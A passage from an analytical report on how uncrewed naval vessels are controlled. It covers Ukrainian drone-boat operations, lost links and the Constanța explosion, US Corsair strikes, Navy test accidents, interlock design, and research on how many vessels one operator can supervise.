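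The proposals would not stop a government that wanted a confrontation. Shugart doubts that they would have prevented the Russian jet from interfering with the American Reaper in 2023. He would let either side suspend all the rules except the ban on nuclear weapons at any time. This might make an agreement easier to reach, but it would also let governments abandon the rules during a crisis. Shugart thinks they might, partly because an unmanned craft gives them a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, a way to show resolve without endangering a crew.

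## How have navies controlled these vessels in war?

Ukraine had lost most of its navy by the time it began sending explosive boats against the Russian fleet in 2022. Its military and domestic intelligence services run separate boat programmes. Much of the public information about how the boats are controlled comes from Group 13, the military intelligence boat unit, whose officers give interviews masked and choose what to reveal. Their claims are more reliable where a video, a wreck or another government supports them.

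### Steering a boat into a ship

Group 13's operators steer its Magura boats from suitcase-sized consoles with joysticks, screens and safety switches, according to The Independent. In a CNN interview summarised in RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian drone operator reveals details of destroying Russian boat Ivanovets*, an operator said they control the boats over Starlink. They can program the boats in advance for long crossings of the Black Sea, the operator said, but a pilot monitors each boat the whole way. The operator compared steering by hand to a jeweller's work, because squeezing the control slightly too hard can mean losing control of the boat.

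A mission can combine supervised autonomy on the crossing with remote control on the final approach. Remote control needs a much better link, because at 35 knots a one-second video delay puts the boat 18 metres ahead of where the operator sees it, about a third of the length of a small missile ship. The operator needs the best connection close to the target, where enemy jamming is also likely to be strongest.

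A hunt can last for days, and BBC's *Ukraine war* reports that operators must concentrate throughout. Ukraine usually sends several boats against one ship. In Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *The first drone is a "bully"* (2024), Group 13's commander, call sign Thirteen, says it doesn't matter where the first boat hits, as long as it starts a fight.

The link also lets operators change the target. In February 2024, Group 13's boats were at sea to attack another target when new intelligence showed a large Russian landing ship, the *Tsezar Kunikov*, heading straight for them. Operators redirected the boats and sank the ship, according to Thirteen's account in Ukrainska Pravda's *The war at sea rages on* (2025). Without a link, boats on a pre-authorised mission would have continued toward the original target. The account does not make clear whether the operators needed a superior's permission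 to switch.

### Missiles and aircraft launched from boats

Group 13's larger boat, the Magura V7, carries weapons instead of ramming its target. On 2 May 2025, Ukraine sent three of them into the Black Sea and two fired at Russian jets, RBC-Ukraine reports. Kyrylo Budanov, then head of military intelligence, said they shot down two Su-30 fighters with American Sidewinder missiles. The War Zone could not verify his claim in *Two Russian Su-30 Flankers Downed By AIM-9s Fired From Drone Boats*. A video on social media shows one jet being hit, and earlier Ukrainian statements mentioned only one jet and a different missile, so the evidence for the first shoot-down is better than for the second.

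According to The War Zone's *AIM-9X Being Used By Ukraine’s Drone Boats To Engage Russian Jets*, the missiles sit on rails that crews can tilt upward but apparently not swing sideways. A person or software therefore has to turn the whole boat toward the aircraft, though the aim can be less precise if the missile's seeker covers a wide angle. After launch, the missile homes in on heat and needs no link. The V7 uses the same kind of console as the ramming boats, which suggests that a person decides when to fire, but Ukraine has not published the procedure.

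Boats also carry small aircraft. The Ukrainian manufacturer Wild Hornets reported in April 2026 that one of its interceptor drones had taken off from a USV and shot down a Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone. A human piloted the interceptor, according to Janes. In late July, Group 13 used Magura boats to bring attack drones within reach of Crimea, where the drones destroyed a radar system's command vehicle, according to a military intelligence statement in Reform.news' *Ukraine’s Military Intelligence Uses Sea Drones to Launch UAV Attacks* (2026).

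These missions need control of both the boat and the aircraft. If the aircraft's signals pass through the boat, an enemy who jams the boat's link cuts off both.

### Starlink's limits, jamming and capture

Ukraine's first serious problem with the link came from its supplier, a company outside the chain of command that could prevent an attack by withholding coverage. In September 2022, explosive Ukrainian craft approaching the Russian fleet at Sevastopol lost their Starlink connection and washed ashore without exploding, according to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX. Isaacson first wrote that Musk had told engineers to switch off coverage within 100 kilometres of the Crimean coast. He later corrected this, saying that coverage there was already off and that Musk had refused an emergency request to switch it on. Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX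 complicit in a major act of war.

A coverage boundary is easier to plan for than jamming, because a navy can find out where coverage ends. A boat travelling at 35 knots would take about an hour and a half to cover the last 100 kilometres without a link. With working satellite navigation, it could still reach a bridge or a pier. If an enemy jammed satellite navigation, the boat would have to rely on inertial navigation, whose typical errors would put it between 300 metres and three kilometres off course by the end. To hit anything, and certainly a moving ship, it would then need a second link or software that can recognise the target.

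Ukraine's designers say they have built backup communications and navigation into their drone boats. The export specification for the Magura V5 lists satellite communications, a radio network that can use an aircraft as a relay, and satellite, inertial and visual navigation. *Explosion of Ukrainian naval drone in Romania’s Constanța port triggers fresh tensions* (Ernst, 2026) reports that newer versions of the Sea Baby, the domestic security service's boat, have used redundant communications since 2025. When the service presented an upgraded model in October 2025, it also described AI that helps distinguish friend from foe and a self-destruct system with several layers. None of this establishes that a Sea Baby has ever found and hit a ship after losing every link.

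Self-destruction is a response to capture, since a captured boat could help an enemy build a better jammer or copy the boat. The War Zone's *Explosive-Packed Ukrainian Drone Boat Found 900 Miles Away In Turkey* mentions a video from September 2025 that purportedly shows Russian forces with a captured Magura.

Russia has built its own boats, which also depend on Starlink. In June 2026, Ukraine's navy reported destroying three of them before they reached the coast. An adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry said the boats carried Starlink terminals, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s sea drones run on smuggled Starlink*.

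### Armed boats adrift

Boats that lose contact do not always sink or explode. In April 2024, people found one floating upside down in Romanian waters, carrying a Soviet-era warhead of about 500 kilograms, according to MCAC's *Sea Drone Found In Black Sea Is American Boat* (2024). The number of known cases rose in 2025 and 2026.

On 29 September 2025, Turkish fishermen near Trabzon found a Magura V5 naval drone and mistook it for a fibreglass fishing boat. They lifted it onto their vessel and brought it into harbour. The authorities found 300 kilograms of explosives inside it and cleared the port of ships, according to UNN's *Turkish fishermen caught an unknown sea drone with explosives*. Navy specialists disabled the drone and towed it away. RBC-Ukraine's *Sea drone discovered off the coast of Türkiye* reports that another turned up off the Turkish coast about a week later.

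An armed USV may still be dangerous after it runs aground. On 20 March 2026, an armed AEGIR-W, an American-made USV, washed ashore in the Turkish province of Ordu. Marine Insight's *Turkey Destroys Armed US-Made Drone Vessel After It Washes Ashore* (2026) reports that the military found it still active and destroyed it in a controlled explosion.

In May, Greek fishermen found a Magura moving in circles with its engine running in a cave on the island of Lefkada, according to The Maritime Executive's *Greek Fisherman Find Ukrainian Drone Boat in the Ionian Sea* (2026). Experts found explosives aboard. A maritime security source quoted by DW suggested that the boat had drifted off course after a signal failure or had been part of a larger shipment. Circling could have been its fallback state, but a stuck rudder would also make it circle.

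Governments sometimes disagree about whose boat a drifting vessel was. In December 2025, Romanian divers blew up a craft drifting 36 nautical miles east of the port of Constanța. Romania's defence ministry identified it as a Sea Baby, but Ukraine's domestic intelligence service said it had lost none of the Sea Babies it had on operations in the Black Sea, according to Baird Maritime's *Romania says it destroys maritime drone in Black Sea; Ukraine denies involvement*.

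### The explosion in Constanța

The best-documented loss of control began on the afternoon of 4 June 2026, when Ukraine lost contact with four Sargan-3000 boats near Sevastopol, about 250 kilometres from the Romanian coast. The boats were heading for the eastern Black Sea. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic warfare and said it could not restore communications. Agerpres' *MApN* (2026) reports this account, taken from Ukraine's answers to 14 questions from Romania's defence minister, along with the Romanian timeline.

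At 06:20 the next morning, Romania's maritime authorities reported an object floating near Berth 78 in Constanța, the country's largest port. At 09:54, the Ukrainian navy told the Romanian navy when the four boats would self-destruct. It could not cancel the command because it had no contact with the boats. Romanian teams evacuated the area, and the boat near the berth exploded at 10:27, about 500 metres from an oil terminal. Nobody was hurt. The other three also exploded that day, one of them just outside the port.

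Early reports differed on the cause of the explosion. Militarnyi's *Surface Drone Explodes in Romania’s Port of Constanța* (2026) mentions both a collision with a floating barrier and a timer. The timer is the better explanation, since Romania's president said the boat exploded at exactly the time Ukraine had given (Agerpres, 2026).

The two governments also described the warning differently. Ernst reports that Romania first said port staff had found one boat before Ukraine confirmed, at around 06:20, that four were missing. Ukraine's navy said it had provided the necessary information but did not say when. According to Romania's later timeline, the port had 33 minutes' notice of the explosion, although Ukraine had lost contact the previous afternoon.

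The distances make it hard to believe that the boat was drifting, as officials said. If it lost contact between noon and six in the evening, it covered 250 kilometres in 12 to 18 hours, averaging 7 to 11 knots. A one-knot current would have carried it about 35 kilometres at most. The Maritime Executive's *Mystery Surrounds Drone Explosion in Port of Constanta* (2026) reports that it also ended up about three nautical miles inside the harbour entrance, beyond a gap about 18 metres wide.

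The engine was therefore probably running for much of the night. A boat that held its last course toward the eastern Black Sea should have moved away from Romania. A programmed return or false satellite-navigation signals would better explain its movement, but neither government has explained what the software was doing.

The self-destruct timer worked, but it ran for at least 16 hours after contact failed, whereas the 1907 Hague Convention gives an unanchored mine one hour to become harmless. A shorter timer would probably have destroyed the boat in open water, but it would also have destroyed boats whose operators might have regained contact. Ukraine has not said whether the timer started at launch or when the link failed. A timer that starts at launch has to cover the whole mission, so a boat that loses contact early may stay armed for many hours.

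Romania's defence minister asked Ukraine to program its boats to self-destruct in a safe area, outside Romania's zones of interest. But a boat could still explode in a harbour if it wrongly calculated that it was far out at sea, for instance because of false satellite signals.

The two navies also agreed on procedures for warning each other, and Romania asked for a permanent technical channel between them. On 20 August, a Romanian F-16 fired its cannon at a naval drone drifting near a gas platform, Romania's Ministry of National Defence announced. The minister used the new channel to confirm that the drone was not Ukrainian, according to The Kyiv Independent. Communication between the governments lets people find out whose boat has been lost and when it might explode, but it does not restore control over the boat.

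### How many boats reached their targets?

Ukraine has not published reliable totals of how many boats it has launched and lost. The clearest count comes from the attack on the missile boat *Ivanovets* in early 2024. The operator quoted in LB.ua's *DIU* (2024) said that Group 13 used ten Magura boats and that six hit the ship.

Six out of ten is not a typical hit rate, because Ukraine chose to publicise an attack that sank its target. If each boat had a 20% chance of hitting, every attack used ten boats, and sinking the ship took three hits, about a third of the attacks would succeed. In those attacks, an average of 35% of the boats would hit, so a reader who heard only about the sinkings would think the hit rate was 35% instead of 20%.

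Russia's figures are no more reliable. Thirteen says that Russian pilots falsely report destroying boats because they are afraid to get close, according to Odessa Journal's *The activity of Ukrainian maritime drones in the Black Sea waters*. He has a motive to say this, but even an honest pilot who fires at a small boat at night may not know whether it sank.

Counts of boats found adrift give only a minimum for losses, because they exclude boats that sank or that Russia recovered. iPress.ua (2026) reports that in July 2026 Romania's defence minister said the country had found and destroyed five naval drones at sea, some carrying explosives and some only wreckage. Four were found before the Constanța explosion.

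### The Houthis' simple control

Explosive boats do not need Starlink or much software. The Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen, hit a Saudi frigate with one in January 2017, and a US admiral described the boat as remote-controlled. In June 2024, another hit the cargo ship *Tutor* in the Red Sea, and the ship later sank. The attacking boat looked like a fishing boat and appeared to carry dummies in place of a crew.

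Someone nearby can steer such a boat by radio, or set it on a fixed heading toward a large, slow ship. A boat on a fixed heading is hard to stop electronically because it has no control signal to jam, but nobody can call it back. It also cannot follow a target that turns, so it is not autonomous in any useful sense.

### American Corsairs in the war with Iran

The United States first used USVs in combat in 2026. It used the Corsair, a 7.3-metre boat from the Texas company Saronic that can carry about 450 kilograms at up to 35 knots. Task Force 59, the US Navy's unmanned-systems unit in Bahrain, began fielding Corsairs in the region in late March, according to a military spokesman quoted by Defense News.

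On 8 June, an Army Apache helicopter went down off Oman. A Corsair drone boat reached the two crew members about two hours later and carried them to another spot on the water, where a helicopter picked them up, according to Nextgov's *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea* (2026). Some press reports said the boat had also located them. US Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East, said more cautiously that Task Force 59 had "assisted", as Breaking Defense's *In first, US uses sea drones in combat in Iran strikes* notes. Finding two people in dark water by itself would require much more of the boat's software than travelling to a position that someone else supplied.

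On 12 July, three Corsairs carrying explosives hit a maintenance facility for submarines and ships at Bandar Abbas, Iran's main naval base on the Strait of Hormuz. CENTCOM's *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026) calls the strike successful, but its video ends right after the explosions, so it does not show how much damage they did. A defence official told USNI News that CENTCOM had run the operation directly, not through Task Force 59 or the Navy, according to The Aviationist (2026), so the task force's usual procedures may not have applied.

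| Question | What is public | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the target? | Central Command ran the strike | Which officer or official approved it, and when |
| Who steered? | The boats approached one at a time, and one filmed its final approach | Whether a person steered or the software followed waypoints |
| Could anyone recall the boats? | Nothing specific to this strike | Whether they could receive an abort command, and what they would do if the link failed |
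| How many took part? | Three hit the port | How many the United States launched |
| Did Iran jam them? | Nothing | Whether any boat lost its link on the way |

One Corsair must have sent the video from its bow before the explosion destroyed the camera, so at least one link was working close to the target. But a boat can send video without anyone steering it, and its command link may fail separately.

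The target also made the attack easier to control. A maintenance dock does not move, so someone could choose it from satellite images days earlier and give the boats its coordinates. The software did not have to tell one ship from another. The video shows what analysts identified as a small submarine on the dock, but a boat aimed at the dock would have hit the same place even if Iran had moved the submarine that morning.

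Eight of Saronic's Corsairs covered more than 4,500 nautical miles in a test lasting several days, and the company said the test included operations without communications, according to gCaptain. gCaptain does not report how long the blackouts lasted, whether anyone was jamming the boats, or how often people had to step in. The Jerusalem Post describes the Corsair as designed to work alone or in swarms, with a human operator in the loop over a data link, but this description of the design does not show what an operator did at Bandar Abbas.

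Aircraft, ships and aerial drones also hit Iranian air defences, coastal radars and small boats in the same wave as the strike, according to gCaptain (2026). Three boats got through under those conditions, but that is weak evidence that they could do so against an enemy whose radars and jammers were all working.

### Control under jamming

The successful attacks that Ukraine has described in most detail relied on a working link. There is no well-documented public case of a boat that lost every link and then found and hit a moving ship. Such an attack may have happened without becoming public, since a navy with software that capable would have good reason to keep it secret.

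Published videos of these attacks are a particularly misleading sample because they come mostly from missions on which communications kept working. If a boat transmits video until it hits its target, its owner can publish the footage, but if the link fails an hour earlier, there is usually no footage of the attack. Watching more of these videos would therefore not reveal how often jamming works.

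Sending several boats gives much less protection against lost contact if they all use the same satellite network or pass through the same jamming. Ukraine lost contact with all four boats near Sevastopol, and a Starlink outage during US tests in 2025 cut off two dozen. A second radio also helps much less if the jammer covers its frequencies too.

At Constanța, the known danger came from a self-destruct timer that people had set in advance. Jamming prevented them from cancelling it when the boat ended up in a port. Much of the debate about autonomous weapons concerns a more complicated danger, software that might choose a target after the link fails.

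## What has gone wrong in tests and accidents?

Peacetime accidents are often easier to reconstruct than wartime losses, because no enemy is jamming the boats and official investigators sometimes publish their findings. The best known are three American accidents in 2024 and 2025, which all happened during tests or on the way to them. None is known to have started with a lost communications link.

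### The rowing boat in Baltimore

On 7 August 2024, a GARC, a 16-foot autonomous vessel, hit a rowing boat in Baltimore. Its team had switched off its collision avoidance for a test, leaving human observers to spot other boats. In January 2026, the US Coast Guard found that the observers were too few and inattentive. It referred to five factors behind the collision but listed only four, so the public explanation may be incomplete.

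A team can have good reasons to switch off collision avoidance, such as measuring how well a boat holds a course when it isn't swerving around traffic. But the observers then become the safeguard, and they should have prevented the collision in Baltimore. At 20 knots, a boat covers about 150 metres while an observer looks away for 15 seconds. Rowers in its path may not see it coming, since they usually face backwards.

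Keeping other boats out of the test area would also have worked, as would setting a low speed limit while the collision avoidance was off. Either would have made the result depend less on how well the observers concentrated.

### The boat under tow

On 23 June 2025, a support boat was towing an unmanned boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California for a Navy exercise when the unmanned boat's engine started. The unmanned boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

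Naval Information Warfare Systems Command, the Navy organization responsible, said that a preliminary investigation pointed to an "inadvertent command that turned the engine on". According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the organization did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent the command. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes the command to a human participant, but the Navy has not publicly confirmed this.

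Where the command came from matters less than the fact that the boat obeyed it. People press wrong buttons and programs send wrong messages, so a designer should expect a stray command sooner or later. A boat under tow almost never has a good reason to start its engine on a single remote command, so this boat should have ignored it. Although its engine was off, the boat could still receive and obey a command to start it.

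### One boat runs over another

A few weeks later, in July, the Navy was testing several unmanned boats off California when one of them stalled. While officials were trying to fix what they took to be a software fault, a second boat approached from starboard at high speed. It hit a wave, left the water, struck the stalled boat and went over its foredeck. Reuters obtained videos of the collision and identified the makers as Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive concluded from the pictures that a BlackSea GARC had run over a Saronic Corsair.

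Two safeguards should have prevented this. The moving boat's collision avoidance should have steered it around the stalled boat, as the collision regulations require when another vessel cannot manoeuvre. It is not public whether that function was on, or whether it failed to detect the stalled boat. The test team could also have stopped every boat as soon as one stalled. At 30 knots, a boat covers 500 metres in about 32 seconds, which is too little time to diagnose a software fault but enough to send a stop command.

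Reuters attributes both California accidents to a mixture of software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. Its only source for this is an unnamed person it describes as having direct knowledge of the matter. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment, and Reuters does not specify which failures occurred in which accident.

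After the July collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, two people told Reuters. L3Harris had supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. The pause does not prove that the software was at fault, and L3Harris said it stood behind the product's safety.

### Two programs, one boat

If the unnamed source is right, part of the problem was the connection between two programs. The onboard software operates the engine and rudder, while the autonomy software, which may come from a different company, determines where the boat should go. Each program keeps its own record of what mode the boat is in and who controls it, and the two records can diverge.

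Suppose an operator puts a boat into standby for towing. The onboard software records the change, but the message never reaches the autonomy software, which still lists the boat as under its control and sends the next speed order. If the onboard software checks only that the order comes from a recognised sender, the engine starts. Engineers who tested either program by itself might find nothing wrong. No public evidence shows that this happened in June, but it would fit the description.

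Conflicting records could also cause a collision like the one in July. For example, a program directing several boats might record a stalled boat as still moving along its route, then send another boat through the stalled boat's actual position.

One remedy is for the boat to keep a control number that goes up by one whenever control changes hands. The onboard software rejects any order that does not carry the current number. In the towing example, switching to standby would raise the number from 7 to 8, and the late order, still marked 7, would have no effect. This is one way to enforce the principle in IMO's code for merchant ships that only one location has control at a time.

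### Interlocks

An interlock is a mechanism that prevents an action unless certain conditions are met. For example, a microwave oven will not run with its door open. Unlike a written procedure, an interlock does not depend on anyone remembering it at the moment of danger.

For a towed boat, the interlock could be a pin in the towing fitting. The crew would have to remove the pin to attach a line, and removing it would break the engine's starting circuit. No command could then start the engine, whether from a tired operator, a faulty program or an intruder. A fault in the circuit, such as a corroded wire, should also leave the engine off.

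A cheaper version is a "tow" mode in which the onboard software rejects all engine commands. It needs no new hardware, but someone has to select it, and it relies on software that may be faulty.

Interlocks have drawbacks. If the towline breaks near a breakwater, the boat needs its engine quickly, but someone may have to climb aboard to replace the pin first. A software interlock can allow a remote override in two steps, first leaving tow mode and then starting the engine, so that a single stray command can't start it. A navy may also worry that a broken interlock will disable a boat in combat, and people tend to bypass interlocks that get in their way.

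The Baltimore test could also have used a software interlock that limited the boat to 4 knots when collision avoidance was off, unless an observer held down a button. If an observer needs five seconds to react, a boat travels about 10 metres in that time at 4 knots, compared with about 51 metres at 20 knots. The speed limit is more dependable than the button, because somebody could tape the button down, and even an observer holding it might not be looking at the water.

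Crewed boats have similar accidents. WorkBoat's *NTSB determines cause of containership fishing vessel collision* describes how the mate of the fishing vessel *Tremont* tried to repair its gyrocompass while the autopilot was steering by it. Adjusting the compass changed the heading the autopilot received, and the boat turned toward a container ship, collided with it and sank. An interlock that disconnected the autopilot during compass repairs would probably have prevented the turn.

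### Holding position on Lake Erie

Three days after the Baltimore collision, a motorboat ran over a research USV on Lake Erie. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US government's weather and ocean agency, was using the USV, a 16-foot SeaTrac SP-48, to collect water samples. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, released its findings on 27 October 2026.

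The USV was in a hold mode that returned it to preset waypoints whenever it drifted more than 150 feet away. The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026) reports that its remote pilot was working from home and its navigation cameras were off. At about 7:12 p.m., a 45-foot recreational boat hit the USV at about 20 knots. The impact threw the boat's operator to the deck, causing minor injuries, and the wrecked USV jammed in one of the boat's propellers.

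The recreational boat's operator had six decades of boating experience but little chance of seeing the USV, which showed only about a foot of hull in three-foot waves. The USV had no way to sound a warning, and its fibreglass hull would have reflected little radar. The recreational boat was not using radar or AIS, the automatic identification system vessels use to broadcast their positions, and was not required to at its size. Published accounts differ on whether AIS would have helped. The Maritime Executive reports that it would have revealed the USV, while *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the AIS and radar typical of local pleasure boats would probably not have detected it.

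The USV lacked a lookout. Its software could not assess or avoid traffic, and the NTSB judged the pilot's passive monitoring inadequate for an area that recreational boats often cross. Closer attention might not have been enough, because the cameras were off and the other boat was broadcasting nothing, so the pilot may have had no sign that it was coming. Even with the cameras on, the pilot would have had to react early, because the boat covered its last 200 metres in about 20 seconds, roughly the time people need just to take over an automated vessel.

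As far as is known, the hold mode worked. It kept the USV where the pilot had put it, on a route used by fast boats. Holding position is also a common fallback after a lost link, but a small boat that stays put in traffic, with no lookout and no way to move aside, is an obstacle that others may not see.

A British accident may turn out to be similar. At 12:13 on 19 September 2025, the *Iceni Legend*, a 22-metre vessel carrying workers to a wind turbine, collided with X18, a survey USV less than five metres long, 25 nautical miles off the English coast. X18 sank, and the larger vessel took on water at the bow but returned to port unaided. Nobody was hurt. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch has finished investigating, but its *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) gives no causes. It records clear skies and a low sun. CHIRP's *Collision between an uncrewed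 surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*, an anonymised account from a British confidential reporting scheme, seems to describe the same collision. In that account, the crewed vessel was heading into the sun's bright reflection and nobody aboard saw the USV.

### Would more testing have helped?

In the Navy's defence, tests exist to find faults. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told Reuters that the Navy would have to adapt its tactics as it learned what the systems could and couldn't do, and a Pentagon spokesperson described the tests as part of a "competitive and iterative approach". A boat that stalls off California does much less harm than one that stalls in battle, and the setbacks did not stop the Navy from using either type. Defense One reported on a Saronic boat's part in rescuing a helicopter crew in June 2026, and in July the Navy confirmed the GARC's first live-fire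 training exercise (Barrett, 2026, *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise*), but neither event shows that anyone has fixed the earlier faults.

The defence is convincing for some of the faults and weak for others.

| What went wrong | Would more testing cure it? |
|---|---|
| A boat stalled (July 2025) | Probably, if the cause was a software fault |
| A moving boat failed to avoid it (July 2025) | Probably, if its collision avoidance was on |
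| Onboard and autonomy software reportedly failed to communicate (June or July 2025) | Only if the tests run both programs together and interrupt the messages between them |
| A boat under tow obeyed an engine command (June 2025) | Unlikely, unless someone thinks to test a boat under tow |
| Other boats kept moving after one stalled (July 2025) | No, the team needs a rule for stopping them all |
| Inattentive observers replaced collision avoidance (Baltimore) | No, more tests run this way repeat the danger |
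| A pilot monitored passively with the cameras off (Lake Erie) | No, this was routine operation |

The towed boat shows how inefficient testing can be. Suppose a boat receives one stray engine command in every 200 hours of operation and spends 1% of its time under tow. A stray command will reach a boat under tow once in every 20,000 hours of operation. A fleet of 20 boats running eight hours a day would take 125 days, on average, to produce one such event, and someone would be in the towing boat when it happened. Engineers could find the same fault in an afternoon by listing every state the boat can be in and asking which commands it should accept in each.

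Tests also endanger people who have not agreed to take part. A support-boat captain knows that the boat behind is experimental, but a rower in a harbour may not. A team testing whether its software works needs protection that does not depend on that software, such as an empty stretch of water or an independent way to cut the engine.

After the June accident, the Navy command paused work to review safety and said it was adding safety procedures. The July collision happened in a separate test, and the Navy has not said whether the new procedures applied there. It also has not published a full investigation of either accident, which makes it harder for other teams and manufacturers to learn from them. This matters more when production is fast, because any design flaw would soon be in many boats. Reuters reported that BlackSea was building dozens of GARCs a month by August 2025.

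Civil investigators have been more open, but regulation has been slow. The NTSB wants NOAA to match its remote monitoring to what each vessel can do by itself, its operating mode and its location. It also asked the U.S. Coast Guard to set national standards for the visibility and collision avoidance of uncrewed vessels. In June 2026, the Coast Guard published a work instruction on overseeing unmanned, autonomous and remote-control operations. But two broader policy documents, in draft since September 2020 and July 2021, were still unpublished when the NTSB finished its report, according to *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults 'Uncrewed Vessel' Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026).

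## How many vessels can one person supervise?

The remote pilot on Lake Erie was responsible for a single vessel and still did nothing to prevent the collision. Navies would like each person to supervise more than one, because much of the saving from sailing without a crew would disappear if every USV needed its own watch team ashore. Civil shipping faces the same pressure. Man and Persson, who study planned remote operation centres for electric ferries, note that operators there may have to supervise several vessels at once.

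The number of vessels matters because a person is on the loop only if they can notice a problem, understand it and intervene in time. Suppose a vessel will hit something in 20 seconds while its operator spends two minutes on another. The first vessel is effectively unsupervised, much as it would be after a lost link, even though the operator is nominally supervising both. The operator may still take the blame, one of the concerns the University of York identified in trials with maritime practitioners.

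Christensen and colleagues report that most remote operation centres give each operator only one vessel. They knew of no published demonstration of one person supervising several vessels acceptably in realistic conditions. Ukraine's Group 13, which has far more practice than any laboratory, also assigns a pilot to each boat.

### The standard estimate

The usual way to estimate the number comes from research on robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after its user stops paying attention to it. Interaction time is how long the user then needs to deal with it, most of which usually goes on thinking rather than pressing buttons. For vessels, their formula becomes:

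number supervised = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If a vessel can safely be left alone for 10 minutes and each intervention takes 2 minutes, one person can supervise 10/2 + 1 = 6 vessels. After attending to one vessel, the operator spends 2 minutes on each of the other five and returns to the first just as its 10 minutes run out.

This works only if the vessels take turns. Real vessels need help at irregular times, so sometimes two need it at once and one has to wait. A simple queueing model gives a rough estimate of the wait. The table below uses the same averages, 10 minutes alone and 2 minutes per intervention, but both times vary at random (with exponential distributions).

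| Vessels per operator | Share of time the operator is busy | Chance that a vessel needing help has to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0% | none |
| 2 | 32% | 17% | 20 seconds |
| 3 | 47% | 32% | 45 seconds |
| 6 | 81% | 72% | nearly 3 minutes |
| 12 | almost 100% | 99% | 12 minutes |

With six vessels, the operator is free almost a fifth of the time, yet a vessel that needs help waits nearly three minutes on average. That wait may be fine for a patrol boat with a puzzling radar contact in open water, but it is too long if another vessel is about to hit the boat.

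The estimate fails when all the vessels need help at once. If an outage like the one off California in August 2025 left 24 boats each needing two minutes of attention, one operator would take 48 minutes to help them all. The last boat would wait 46 minutes, and by then the first ones would be overdue for attention again. Even four operators, the number the formula gives for 24 boats, would take 12 minutes. An enemy with a jammer can cause this on purpose, so a navy that staffs its control stations for an average day will have too few people during an attack.

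Olsen and Goodrich recognized other limits. Robots in a crowded space get in one another's way, so adding more may not help. Interaction time also tends to rise with the number of robots, because the user has to remember what each one was doing. If looking after six vessels raised it from two minutes to three, the formula would give only four vessels. Neglect time is also an unreliable measure, because a designer can lengthen it just by making the robot slower. Slowing down is a poor choice for a delivery robot but may be a good one for a survey boat in traffic.

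More recently, *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) suggests that the estimate is too high even in ordinary conditions. It tested the two most common versions of the formula and found that both overestimate how many robots one person can run. It also distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator believes it can. In the example above, an operator who trusts a vessel for only 5 of its 10 minutes will check it too often and have time for three vessels instead of six. An operator who trusts it for 20 minutes will feel able to take on eleven and will get to each of them too late.

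### Experiments with remote ship operators

The best experimental evidence on ships comes from the Shore Control Lab at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology in Trondheim. For *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (2024), Cheng, Veitch and colleagues recruited 32 people, half of them licensed navigators and half people who regularly played video games. The participants sat at a control station and watched a simulation of milliAmpere2, a small autonomous passenger ferry built to cross a 100-metre canal. Some supervised one ferry in light traffic, while others supervised three in heavier traffic.

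After 5 or 30 minutes, a ferry got into trouble. It detected a boat about 40 metres away and stopped to give way, as its designers intended, but this left the ferry in the path of a second boat, which it could not handle. The participant had either 20 or 60 seconds to take over by pressing a button and steer clear with a joystick. In some sessions the participant had to notice the danger without a warning from the system.

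Everyone who had 60 seconds took over in time. With 20 seconds, the results varied widely:

| Share who took over within 20 seconds | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| One ferry, fewer than 10 other boats | 100% | 75% |
| Three ferries, 15 other boats | 75% | 0% |

Each of these percentages comes from only a few sessions, so the zero does not mean that the task is impossible. The participants with three ferries also had more traffic to watch, so there is no way to tell how much of the difference came from the extra ferries. The pattern is still hard to dismiss, since ten sessions ended in a collision before the participant took over.

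Three more ended in a collision even though the participant had pressed the button in time. Cheng and colleagues also checked whether the ferry was at least about 15 metres from both boats at takeover. In their statistical model, the chance of a takeover that was both timely and far enough away was 69% with 60 seconds and 20% with 20 seconds. Only a quarter to a third of the participants given 60 seconds kept that distance from both boats once they were steering.

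*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports on the wider experiment behind these results. Participants performed worse when they had three vessels, little time or no decision support. Navigators did no better overall than gamers. Half an hour of monitoring bored people more than five minutes did, but had only a minor effect on their performance. This is mildly reassuring, though a real watch lasts for hours, and people in an experiment expect something to happen.

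Experienced captains give much longer times. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 master mariners how long they need to reach the bridge and understand the situation when a junior officer calls them in an emergency. The average answer was 2.9 minutes, and a few said as much as 10. Captains with more experience did not report being faster. In the most stressful calls they remembered, the captains reported needing about three minutes and having about eight before it would have been too late.

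These figures come from memory and include the walk to the bridge, so an operator already sitting at a console should be quicker. But the captains had an officer on the bridge who had been following events, while an operator who switches from one unmanned vessel to another has to work out what is happening from the screens.

Very little research covers more than three vessels per person. MUNIN, a European research project on unmanned merchant ships, assumed six ships per operator, the same number as in the worked example. According to the student thesis *Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface*, no documented test supports that figure. The thesis compared people monitoring one, three or six vessels, but its 13 participants were far too few to settle the question.

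### Situation awareness and automation bias

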